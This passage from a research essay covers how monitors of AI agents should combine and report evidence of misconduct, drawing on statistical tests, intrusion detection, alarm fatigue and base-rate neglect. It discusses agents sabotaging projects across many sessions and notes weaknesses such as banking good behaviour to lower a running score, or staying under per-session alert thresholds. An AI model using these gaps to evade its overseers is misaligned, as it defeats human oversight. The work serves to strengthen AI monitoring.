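One monitor can also gather evidence over many sessions. *Kairos* (2023), an intrusion detection system for computer networks, links suspicious activity across time windows because some attackers work "low-and-slow", and each of their actions is hard to tell apart from unusual but harmless activity. An agent could likewise do damage over weeks without any one session looking suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

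The classic method is the sequential probability ratio test, from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The program multiplies the likelihood ratios as they arrive and stops when the running product reaches either of two thresholds. If α is the acceptable false positive rate and β the acceptable miss rate, the thresholds are approximately

- **flag** at (1 − β) / α or above
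- **clear** at β / (1 − α) or below

With α at 1% and β at 10%, the program flags the agent at 90 and clears it at 0.1. Suppose it is testing whether an agent has been sabotaging a project throughout five sessions, and that the sessions are independent once we know the answer:

| Session | Likelihood ratio | Running product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Continue |
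| 3 | 6 | 9 | Continue |
| 4 | 4 | 36 | Continue |
| 5 | 3 | 108 | Flag |

No single session had a ratio above 6, but the product of the ratios is 108. The base rate now has to be the share of agents that sabotage projects, because the test covers the agent rather than one transcript. If that share is also 1 in 10,000, the probability that the flagged agent is a saboteur is 1.1%. That justifies a $50 review, but the product would have to reach 2,500 to justify halting the agent.

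Wald's test assumes that an agent is either guilty or innocent from the start. If an agent behaves well for 20 sessions with a ratio of 0.5 each, the test would clear it after four sessions and end. If monitoring continued through all 20, the product would fall to about 1 in a million, and the agent could then misbehave for a long time before the product recovered. A CUSUM, or cumulative sum, avoids this by resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But a CUSUM that runs forever will eventually flag every innocent agent, so designers set its threshold by how often they can tolerate a false alarm.

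Security teams also use cruder totals. Splunk's risk-based alerting, for example, adds points to a risk score for each anomaly (*Peak + Accumulation*, 2026). If innocent behaviour never lowers such a total, an agent can reach the threshold just by doing a lot of work. A running likelihood ratio falls whenever the agent does something more typical of innocent agents than of guilty ones.

Steps within a transcript are rarely independent. AlignmentCheck, for example, reads the agent's earlier actions when it judges the newest one, so one alarming command can raise every later score. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from those scores would count the command many times. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by estimating one ratio for the whole sequence of scores. At each step, a classifier uses all the scores so far to estimate the probability that the agent's final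 answer will be wrong. That probability converts to a likelihood ratio in the same way as a calibrated score.

### Checking after every step

Frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm. If a monitor has a 1% false positive rate at each step and the steps are independent, 63% of innocent 100-step transcripts will trigger at least one alert.

E-values can keep the rate bounded. A running product starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by a factor that averages at most 1 among innocent transcripts, whatever happened earlier. Ville's inequality then guarantees that an innocent transcript's product has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For a 1% limit, the threshold is 100. This holds because the average would still be at most 1 if each innocent transcript's product were frozen on reaching 100, so at most one transcript in 100 can reach it. The agent in the table passes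 this threshold at session 5. The overseer can check after every session without weakening the guarantee.

The guarantee requires correct likelihood ratios, but in practice designers have to estimate them. When Sadhuka and colleagues used thresholds based on Ville's inequality with estimated ratios, the false alarm rate exceeded the limit on two of three datasets. Their own method records the highest ratio that each successful calibration run reached and sets the threshold from those maximums. On a question-answering test with a 40% limit on false alarms, it caught 78% of the failing runs with a false alarm rate of 31%. Applying the same thresholding to the verifier's raw scores caught 36%, with a false alarm rate of 12%.

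Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used a simpler method, calibrating a single threshold on the score at each step. It detected wrong or harmful outputs nearly as well as E-valuator and raised the alarm earlier. One likely reason is that the models supplying the scores had read everything up to that step, so the newest score already reflected the earlier evidence. Accumulating evidence helps more when a monitor sees only one session at a time.

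### What monitors should send each other

Raw alerts leave out the evidence needed to combine reports over time. Suppose a monitor sends one report a day, and the five sessions in the table all fall below its alert threshold. A program that receives only "no alert" would use a ratio of about 0.1 each time. The five ratios would multiply to 1 in 100,000, which is strong evidence of innocence. But the ratios for the underlying scores multiply to 108 in favour of guilt. The program can't correct the error because the monitor never sent the scores.

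Engineers face the same choice when they design networks of sensors that can send only limited data to a central station. *Multi-bit Distributed Detection of Sparse Stochastic Signals over Error-Prone Reporting Channels* (2024) analyses sensors that send rounded measurements or likelihood ratios, and finds that finer rounding improves detection. With one bit, a sensor can send only a raw alert, but with three it can send one of eight score bands. AI monitors don't have this limit, so they can send the unrounded number.

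Monitors should send each other log likelihood ratios for every transcript or step, including those below the alert threshold. They should attach the raw score, the monitor's version and a list of what it read, so that the receiving program can fit a joint model and check for overlap. The program adds the base rate once, at the end. Posteriors would also work, but only if they were unrounded and sent with their base rates.

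A report that suits a program may not suit a person. A program can apply weights fitted on thousands of transcripts and keep a running total for every agent, but a reviewer with a few minutes can't. A reviewer who sees three monitors' ratios side by side may also treat them as independent evidence when they overlap, a mistake known as correlation neglect. The reviewer should therefore get one combined result, already corrected for any overlap. Whether to show it as a ratio, a probability or an alert depends on which leads people to better decisions, and only experiments with people can determine that.

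## What people do with raw alerts

Security teams and hospitals have worked with raw alerts for decades. The closest match to AI monitoring is intrusion detection, where software reads a computer network's records and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Attacks are rare there too, and most alarms are false.

### How rare false alarms have to be

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, asked how accurate such software must be before anyone can use its alarms. The example is a small office with a few dozen computers, which write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000, and the usual formula gives

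precision = 0.00002 × sensitivity / (0.00002 × sensitivity + 0.99998 × false positive rate)

Even software that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower that share to 58%, whereas a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower it to 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what intrusion detection can do. A sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 give a likelihood ratio of 70,000, about 17 times that of the strong band in the running example. Some of the detectors Axelsson reviewed came close to this standard, but others had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

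The standard is based on the claim that people stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. Axelsson took this from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. At a precision of 2%, the office would get about 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson expected the security officer to ignore them all, even with time to check each one.

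### Security analysts at work

Security teams now work with far lower precision than that. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts recorded at a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, though software handled some of them from 2020. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were related to a successful attack.

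Even that figure makes the alerts look more useful than they are, because one attack can set off many alerts. An intruder who broke into a database server in November 2021 triggered more than 1,000. The centre suffered 11 successful attacks in the period, seven of which the network alerts could have revealed. That is one detectable attack for every 16 million alerts.

Many of the other alerts weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense. About 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", where the software correctly detected what it was designed to detect but there was a legitimate explanation. Security staff described benign triggers to Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, who surveyed 20 staff and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). One interviewee had a customer who sold drop-leaf tables. "Drop table" is a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every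 sale set off an alarm. The 99% in the title is another interviewee's estimate of the share of alerts that are false positives, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that these were mostly benign triggers.

An AI monitor will have benign triggers too. If a user tells an agent to delete a database, a monitor that flags the deletion has identified the action correctly, but the agent did nothing wrong. These cases count towards the false positive rate like other false alarms, but they need a different remedy because the monitor lacks information about what the user authorised, which a higher threshold won't provide.

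While some analysts respond to false alarms by ignoring alerts, others feel pressure to pass on anything suspicious in case they miss an attack. Alahmadi and colleagues heard this in interviews with analysts at outside firms that monitor customers' networks. At the US retailer Target in 2013, by contrast, headquarters staff failed to act on a real alarm. Target's new detection software had spotted the malware that thieves were using to steal card data, and a team in Bangalore had passed the alarm to headquarters.

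Recent surveys suggest the problem is getting worse. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) reports that two-thirds of security teams can't keep up with their alerts and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. It calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need 94 analysts working without breaks to spend ten minutes on each alert. A security vendor sponsored that paper, which argues for using AI to help.

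Security staff who can't read every alert take shortcuts, such as suppressing whole classes of alert with blanket rules, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores their tools supply (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*). These habits are part of what they call **alert fatigue**. The paper reviewed 87 studies of AI tools meant to relieve it and found that only a small share had tested their tools in working security centres.

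Analysts often judge an alarm correctly without knowing what caused it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts six cases built from real alarms in their own security centre. The analysts judged correctly whether the alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain the alarms correctly. This is a small study of one centre, but it suggests that a company shouldn't judge its reviewers only by how often their decisions are right, because a reviewer who dismisses a false alarm for the wrong reason may dismiss a true one for the same reason.

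### Alerts in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe a drug that the patient is allergic to or that may interact with another drug the patient takes. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. An override can be the right decision, for example when the doctor knows that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. But a doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten has little reason to read the next one carefully.

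The value of sepsis alerts can vary greatly from place to place. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a medical records software company, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version in 2021 and found that it raised an alert for 18% of hospital patients. It caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.

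Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios below follow from the sensitivity and specificity they report:

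| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 15 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one everywhere. But an alert at MetroHealth is three times as strong as one in Oregon and still less likely to be right, because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth. A doctor who moved between the two hospitals would see the same alert and could not tell that its strength and its probability of being right had changed.

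The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the number of false alerts also depends on how one counts them. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports 6 false alerts for every true one at another hospital group when counting patients, and 24 when counting individual predictions. The count also depends on the unit when an AI monitor scores every step of a transcript, so its designer should report precision for whatever unit the reviewer receives.

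Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a sepsis model's alerts for eight hours after each patient's first one. The model's ability to rank patients by risk fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. Similarly, a company that mutes alerts about an AI agent after one false alarm could miss misconduct later in the same run.

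### Lost time

False alarms do harm in at least three ways, and each has a different remedy. The simplest is that people spend time on them.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) measured this with volunteers from a university, many of them students. Each played a junior analyst who had to decide which alarms to pass to a senior colleague. The alarms concerned "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Some had innocent explanations, such as software that disguises a user's location. One group of 25 people saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, while another group of 26 saw 7 true and 43 false. Nobody knew how reliable the alarms were or learned whether their decisions were right.

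| Median result | Half the alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms took 40% longer to work through the same number of alarms. The paper suggests that people in this group may have seen too few true alarms to learn what one looked like.

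The lower base rate explains most of the fall in precision. In the first group, the prior odds were even and precision was 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, so passing on an alarm had a likelihood ratio of about 4. In the second group, the prior odds were 7 to 43, so people with the same skill would have reached a precision of 39%, close to the actual median of 33% and mean of 42%. Both groups also made the right decision about three-quarters of the time. The extra false alarms made people slower, but there is little sign that they made people's judgment worse.

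The experiment also found no significant difference in the share of true alarms caught, which averaged 78% in the first group and 69% in the second. But each person in the second group saw only seven true alarms, so the experiment could have missed a real decline.

### Ignored alarms

After enough false alarms, people may also stop responding to alarms, which researchers call the **cry-wolf effect**. In experiments by Bliss, by Gérard and Manzey, and by others, participants were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. According to the summary in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, participants complied with the alarms about as often as the alarms were right.

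This habit, known as probability matching, is usually a mistake. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and an operator responds to a random 75% of them. The operator makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), whereas responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time. The operator also ignores a quarter of the real emergencies.

With a monitor whose precision is 0.9%, matching would miss nearly all the misconduct the monitor flags. A reviewer who opened a random 0.9% of the 10,089 alerts in the running example would read about 90 transcripts and probably find one case of misconduct or none. At $50 a review and $20,000 a catch, all 10,089 are worth reading, because the reviews would cost about $500,000 and the catches would bring in up to $1.8 million.

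In the same body of research, participants who could check alarms for themselves did so more often when they knew the system was unreliable, and the checking took time. Those who could not check tended to either comply with every alarm or ignore them all. A reviewer who can open the transcript, and has time to, is therefore less likely to dismiss an alert unread than one who sees only a flag.

### Missed targets

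People can miss rare things even when they look for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find a tool among pictures of other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the **low-prevalence effect**. It differs from the cry-wolf effect in that the searcher looks at the case and decides that nothing is there, rather than skipping it.

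The effect has also appeared in a security task. When Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people look for malicious emails, detection got worse as such emails became rarer. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, the decline appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. That may be why the impossible-travel experiment, in which 14% of the alarms were true, found no clear effect.

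In the running example, only 0.9% of flagged transcripts contain misconduct, which is within the range where the effect appears. If reviewers of raw alerts missed 30% of the 90 cases of misconduct, they would catch 63. They should miss a smaller share in the strong band, where 29% of transcripts contain misconduct. The 30% is only a guide, because reading a transcript for several minutes differs from scanning a picture for a few seconds.

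Practice on true cases might fix this, though more time won't necessarily. Dutt and colleagues trained one group of people on network events of which 52% were threats, and another group on events of which 12% were threats. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were threats. The group that had seen more threats in training caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. This is another reason to plant staged misconduct among the transcripts that reviewers read, which Pistillo and colleagues suggest as a way to test the reviewers. The team has to exclude the planted cases when it estimates the base rate.

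### A simulated reviewer who tires

If false alarms wear reviewers out, sending them more cases could make an AI system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A language model or a set of rules scores 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. The program lets the agent go ahead if the score is below a threshold and otherwise asks a person. The simulated person's reliability, which is the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

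**reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))**

The reviewer catches everything in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%, and it never recovers during the simulation.

Dangerous actions can now get through in two ways. If the threshold is high, the program lets them through without asking. If it is low, the reviewer gets tired and approves them. The safest threshold is somewhere in between:

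| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that the formula assumes fatigue and that nobody has fitted it to data from real people. A simulated reviewer who tires in this way will always do worse beyond some point, so the simulation can't be evidence that real reviewers do, though it does show how much it could matter if they do.

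The 64–72% isn't a target for a real company either. Turan chose difficult actions on purpose, and 83 of the 125 were ones that a person should have approved first or blocked, so the best policy was bound to send most of the set to the reviewer. Where misconduct is as rare as 1 in 10,000, the best share of actions to send would be far smaller.

The formula is more useful for planning reviews. Suppose one reviewer with a capacity of 50 reads all 140 strong-band transcripts in one sitting, in random order. By this formula, the reviewer would catch about 24 of the 40 cases, while three fresh reviewers with the same capacity, reading about 47 transcripts each, would catch all 40. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, but a company could plant staged cases early and late in a shift to test whether dividing the work would help.

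### When an alert is enough

A raw alert is still sometimes the right report. It is quick to read, and software can act on it without waiting for a person. In the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, most of the delay came from stopping the run, so a likelihood ratio or a probability would have saved little time.

An alert also leaves out nothing reviewers need if every alert gets the same response and the designer has set the threshold correctly, which in the running example means at a likelihood ratio of 25. If the company has enough reviewers to open every alert, they don't need to know how far above 25 each transcript is.

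But the right cutoff for opening alerts depends on the base rate of misconduct. If misconduct became ten times rarer, the weak-band alerts would no longer be worth opening, and the reviewer would have no way of noticing because the alerts would look the same as before.

Alerts work less well when reviewers have to choose among them, or when the company has more than one possible response, such as reading the transcript, halting the agent or waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert is costly when attackers are few, while ignoring alerts makes the system useless. It proposes waiting before responding to a signal. An alert that doesn't indicate its strength gives the overseer little help in deciding whether to wait.

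### Graded alarms

A graded alarm can keep most of an alert's simplicity and still show overseers which alerts matter more. It has two or more levels, such as amber for weaker alerts and red for stronger ones. Researchers have also tried a three-colour signal in fact-checking.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested graded alarms on people who were tracking a moving target while watching a set of numbers for a signal. An automated monitor showed how likely a signal was by colour or announced it in a synthetic voice. The alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load.

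*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms, again while participants did a second task. Participants trusted the graded system more, complied with its alarms more often and did better on both tasks. Letting them check the raw data improved their responses to both kinds of alarm, but checking made them worse at the other task only when the alarms were yes-or-no. Graded alarms with the option to check gave the best results.

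Transcript reviewers would have nearly the same combination, since they can open the transcript and usually have other work to do. But the participants did short laboratory tasks in which true alarms were far more common than misconduct is likely to be. In the running example, a red alert would still be wrong 71% of the time, and an amber one 99.5% of the time.

The cry-wolf effect is also most likely to return at the amber level. Reviewers who learn that amber alerts are almost always false may stop opening them, and 50 of the 90 flagged cases are amber. If a company can review only some of the amber alerts, its software should choose them at random so that reviewers don't skip the ones that look dull.

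Colours can also be ambiguous. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of analysts said they processed alerts by severity rating, and a reviewer with that habit could easily read red as "serious" when it means "probably true". An agent that may have sabotaged a safety test deserves attention even if the evidence is weak, while clear proof of a trivial shortcut may not. If a monitor reports both severity and strength of evidence, it should show them separately and label each in words.

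## How people and models neglect base rates

An overseer who sees only an alert has to judge how probable misconduct is, and may neglect the base rate in doing so. Psychologists still disagree about how general this mistake is, which matters to a designer because it bears on whether a better display can prevent the mistake.

### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky (1973) describe the best-known experiment in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They gave people five short personality sketches and asked how probable it was that each person described was an engineer. They told 85 people that the sketches were drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One sketch described Jack, a careful and conservative man who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

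Nobody has to know how strongly the sketch points to an engineer in order to mark the answers. Both groups read the same words, so the likelihood ratio is the same for both and cancels when we divide one group's odds by the other's:

odds with 70 engineers / odds with 30 engineers = (70/30) / (30/70) = 5.44

If the group told there were 30 engineers answers 50%, the group told there were 70 should answer 84%. The groups' average answers were 50% and 55%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 1.2.

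The participants did know how to use a base rate. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man drawn at random and gave no sketch, the typical answers were 30% and 70%, which is correct. They also wrote a sketch of "Dick", a married man of 30 with high ability who was well liked by his colleagues, and designed it to contain no information about his job. The sketch should have left the answers unchanged, but the median answer was 50% in both groups. Participants in the 30% group therefore treated it as evidence for an engineer, with an effective likelihood ratio of 2.3, while those in the 70% group treated it as evidence for a lawyer, with a ratio of 0.43. A monitor that attaches an uninformative summary to every alert could have a similar effect on overseers.

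Warning people that the evidence was poor didn't help much either. In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky had people read sketches of schoolboys and predict which of nine subjects each had gone on to study as a graduate. They told one group that people get about 55% of such predictions right, and another group 27%. The second group was less confident, but still gave its first choices a 56% chance of being right on average. Its rankings were no closer to the base rates than the first group's.

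### The 95% answer

The engineer experiment compares groups, so it can't show what share of people answered correctly. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked a question with one right answer. A disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. If someone tests positive and you know nothing else about them, what is the chance that they have the disease?

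One study asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 in 1,000 people and the test has a 5% false positive rate. The most common answer was 95%. Only 11 people gave the right answer, which is about 2% if the test catches every case (the question didn't give its sensitivity). In a group of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 others test positive, so about one in 51 positive results is correct. The test's likelihood ratio is 20, but moving from odds of 1 to 999 to the 19 to 1 odds implied by an answer of 95% would take a likelihood ratio of about 19,000.

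Doctors still make this mistake. For *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul. They told the physicians the prevalence of a hypothetical disease and the accuracy of a test for it, then asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to have the disease. As before, the median answer was 95% when the correct answer was 2%.

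### A wrong starting point

The Istanbul doctors also estimated the probability of several real diseases before and after a positive test. Their answers let us separate two mistakes that are easy to confuse, giving the evidence too much weight and starting from the wrong base rate. The likelihood ratios below follow from the median estimates and from the figures that Ataç and colleagues took from medical guidelines and research:

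| Disease and test | Doctors, before and after | Effective likelihood ratio | Published figures, before and after | Warranted likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer, smear | 5% to 50% | 19 | 0.01% to 0.14% | 14 |
| Colorectal cancer, stool test | 5% to 40% | 13 | 0.06% to 0.74% | 12 |
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 20% to 85% | 23 | 5% to 6.2% | 1.3 |

For the two cancers, the doctors gave the test roughly the right weight. Their final answers were still at least 50 times too high, because their priors were 80 times too high for colorectal cancer and 500 times too high for cervical cancer. For pneumonia, the prior was only four times too high, and the bigger mistake was treating a nearly worthless X-ray as strong evidence. These are ratios between group medians, so individual doctors may have reasoned differently.

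An overseer who is 50% sure of misconduct after a weak-band alert could have assumed the wrong base rate or ignored the base rate altogether. Printing the base rate beside the alert should help with the first mistake. It may not help with the second, since the doctors who answered 95% to the hypothetical question had just read the prevalence. Asking overseers for a probability both before and after they see the alert would show which mistake they are making.

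### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued in 1995 that much of the problem lay in how researchers worded their questions. One of their problems concerned breast cancer screening. In percentages, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and 9.6% of those without it also test positive. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

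(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

Only 16% of participants solved problems of this kind. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage then gave the same information in natural frequencies. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without it, 95 also test positive. The sum shrinks to

8 / (8 + 95) = 7.8%

and 46% of participants got such problems right.

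Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed that human minds evolved to learn how common things are by encountering cases one at a time, and that percentages are a recent invention that hides this information. Others think counts help because they show which group is part of which, and that any format showing this would work as well. A designer can use counts whichever explanation is right.

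Giving readers counts removes the need to weigh the base rate but doesn't teach them how to weigh it. The figures 8 and 95 already reflect that only 10 women in 1,000 have cancer. Likewise, "90 out of 10,089 flagged transcripts" is a posterior that already accounts for the base rate.

McDowell and Jacobs pooled 35 papers with about 9,600 participants in a 2017 meta-analysis. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives the meta-analysis's main result, which is that 24% of people found the right answer when problems were stated in natural frequencies, compared with 4% when they were stated in probabilities. In individual experiments, the share who succeeded with natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90%.

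Weber and colleagues looked at what the other 76% do wrong. Many of their participants converted the counts back into percentages and then failed at the harder calculation that resulted. The researchers attribute this to habits from school, where German students spend years calculating with probabilities and hardly ever use natural frequencies. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a questionnaire study of 342 college students, found that counts mainly helped those who were good with numbers.

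### Whether neglect is general

Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by resemblance. Because Jack sounds like an engineer, people say he is one and give little weight to the share of engineers in the pool. Critics reply that this describes how people handle written puzzles, not how they judge in general. In experiments where people learn frequencies by seeing cases one at a time, they often take base rates into account, and so do young children and some animals.

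Three-quarters of people still fail with the better format, so percentages can't be the whole problem, though the critics are right that format matters. Job experience doesn't reliably fix it either. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 24 studies and found two in which qualified doctors did no better than medical students. In another, 29% of newly qualified doctors estimated the probability of disease accurately, compared with 15% of more experienced ones. One possible reason is that a doctor who refers a patient to a specialist may never learn the outcome, while participants in a laboratory learn at once how each case turned out. Transcript reviewers could get that feedback if the company told them what each investigation found.

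People can also use the base rate and still get the answer wrong. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, sorted the errors of 329 medical and psychology students. With natural frequencies, the most common error was to give the test's sensitivity as the answer, which ignores the base rate. With likelihood ratios, the most common error was to multiply correctly and then write the odds wrongly, for example as 80 to 920 instead of 80 to 990. Those students had used the base rate but made an arithmetic mistake. Making the base rate harder to miss addresses the first error, while software can prevent the second by doing the calculation.

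### Clinicians and accuracy figures

Medical educators have tried to teach doctors to use likelihood ratios, so doctors give some idea of how trained overseers might cope with them. In one study that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, only 17% of health professionals could define a positive likelihood ratio, while 76% could define sensitivity and 80% could define specificity (1 minus the false positive rate). Whiting and colleagues think this may reflect unfamiliarity rather than difficulty, because doctors rarely encounter likelihood ratios.

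Doctors could know the definitions without being able to use them. Thirteen of the studies gave participants the prior probability and the test's accuracy, then asked for the probability of disease. The share who answered correctly ranged from 0% to 61%, and most of the mistakes after a positive result were overestimates. In one study, 56% of participants thought the disease was more probable after a negative result than before it. An overseer could misread the absence of an alert in the same way.

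Six studies tested whether likelihood ratios led to better estimates than sensitivity and specificity. Whiting and colleagues report in their summary that ratios helped in three studies and hurt in three, but in their fuller account, estimates in one of the last three were equally poor with both kinds of measure. Some studies presented the ratios in words and others as numbers or pictures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Pictures improved the estimates in both studies that tried them.

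Natural frequencies had a better record, with improvements in all five studies that tested them. In one randomised trial, 23% of participants answered correctly when given only probabilities, and 48% when given only natural frequencies. Adding a picture raised these figures to 68% and 73%. The picture therefore helped more than natural frequencies did, and when it was included, the choice between probabilities and natural frequencies made little difference.

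Schulz and colleagues compared natural frequencies with likelihood ratios directly. Each student solved a problem about a virus that infected 10 people in 1,000, once in each format. In the ratio format, the text gave the prior odds as 10 to 990 and said that a positive test made infection eight times more likely, so the answer was odds of 80 to 990. The students also had to work out what two positive tests in a row would mean:

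| Share correct | Natural frequencies | Odds and likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Students did better with ratios on the two-test problem because they only had to multiply by eight again. With counts, they had to work out the rates, apply them to the people who had already tested positive, and then add up the results. Even with ratios, about nine in ten students failed, which is a good reason to leave such calculations to software.

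The students also rated the same test as more accurate when they saw it described with ratios, apparently because "eight times more likely" sounds more impressive than 8 out of 10 and 95 out of 990. A monitor's ratio of 4,000 may impress an overseer even more.

### A trial of four displays

In the largest trial of these formats, Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, recruited 874 doctors through a British website. The doctors read about a patient who might have an invented disease, Green syndrome. Her probability of having it was 50%, and she then tested positive on a test with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Ben-Shlomo and colleagues assigned each doctor at random to one of four displays:

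| Display | How it works | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | States the sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios | 11.8% |
| Nomogram | The doctor draws a straight line from the prior through the likelihood ratio and reads off the posterior | 25.8% |
| Probability-modifying plot | A curve gives the posterior for every prior | 39.9% |
| Natural frequency tree | Divides 1,000 similar patients by disease and test result | 35.3% |

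All four groups also read the text, which gave the likelihood ratio of a positive result as 6. With a prior of 50%, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%. Nearly nine in ten of the doctors who had only the text failed to work this out, which is strong evidence against giving people a likelihood ratio alone and expecting them to convert it to a probability.

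The trial provides much less evidence about base-rate neglect, because it used a prior of 50%, at which ignoring the base rate doesn't change the answer. A doctor who always treated disease and health as equally likely would have got the right answer in the trial, but would be badly wrong at a prior of 1 in 10,000, where a likelihood ratio of 6 gives a probability of 0.06%. The trial therefore tests arithmetic and reading more than neglect, and Ben-Shlomo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain the results would hold for other priors. The plot might lose its advantage when misconduct is rare, because priors of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would both be at its left edge unless the designer used a logarithmic scale.

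Of the doctors who saw the tree, 84% correctly read off that 300 patients with the disease had tested positive, but only 35% gave the right probability. To get it, they still had to add the 50 healthy patients who tested positive and divide 300 by 350. A designer who already has those numbers can print "300 of the 350 patients who test positive have the disease" so that readers don't have to combine them.

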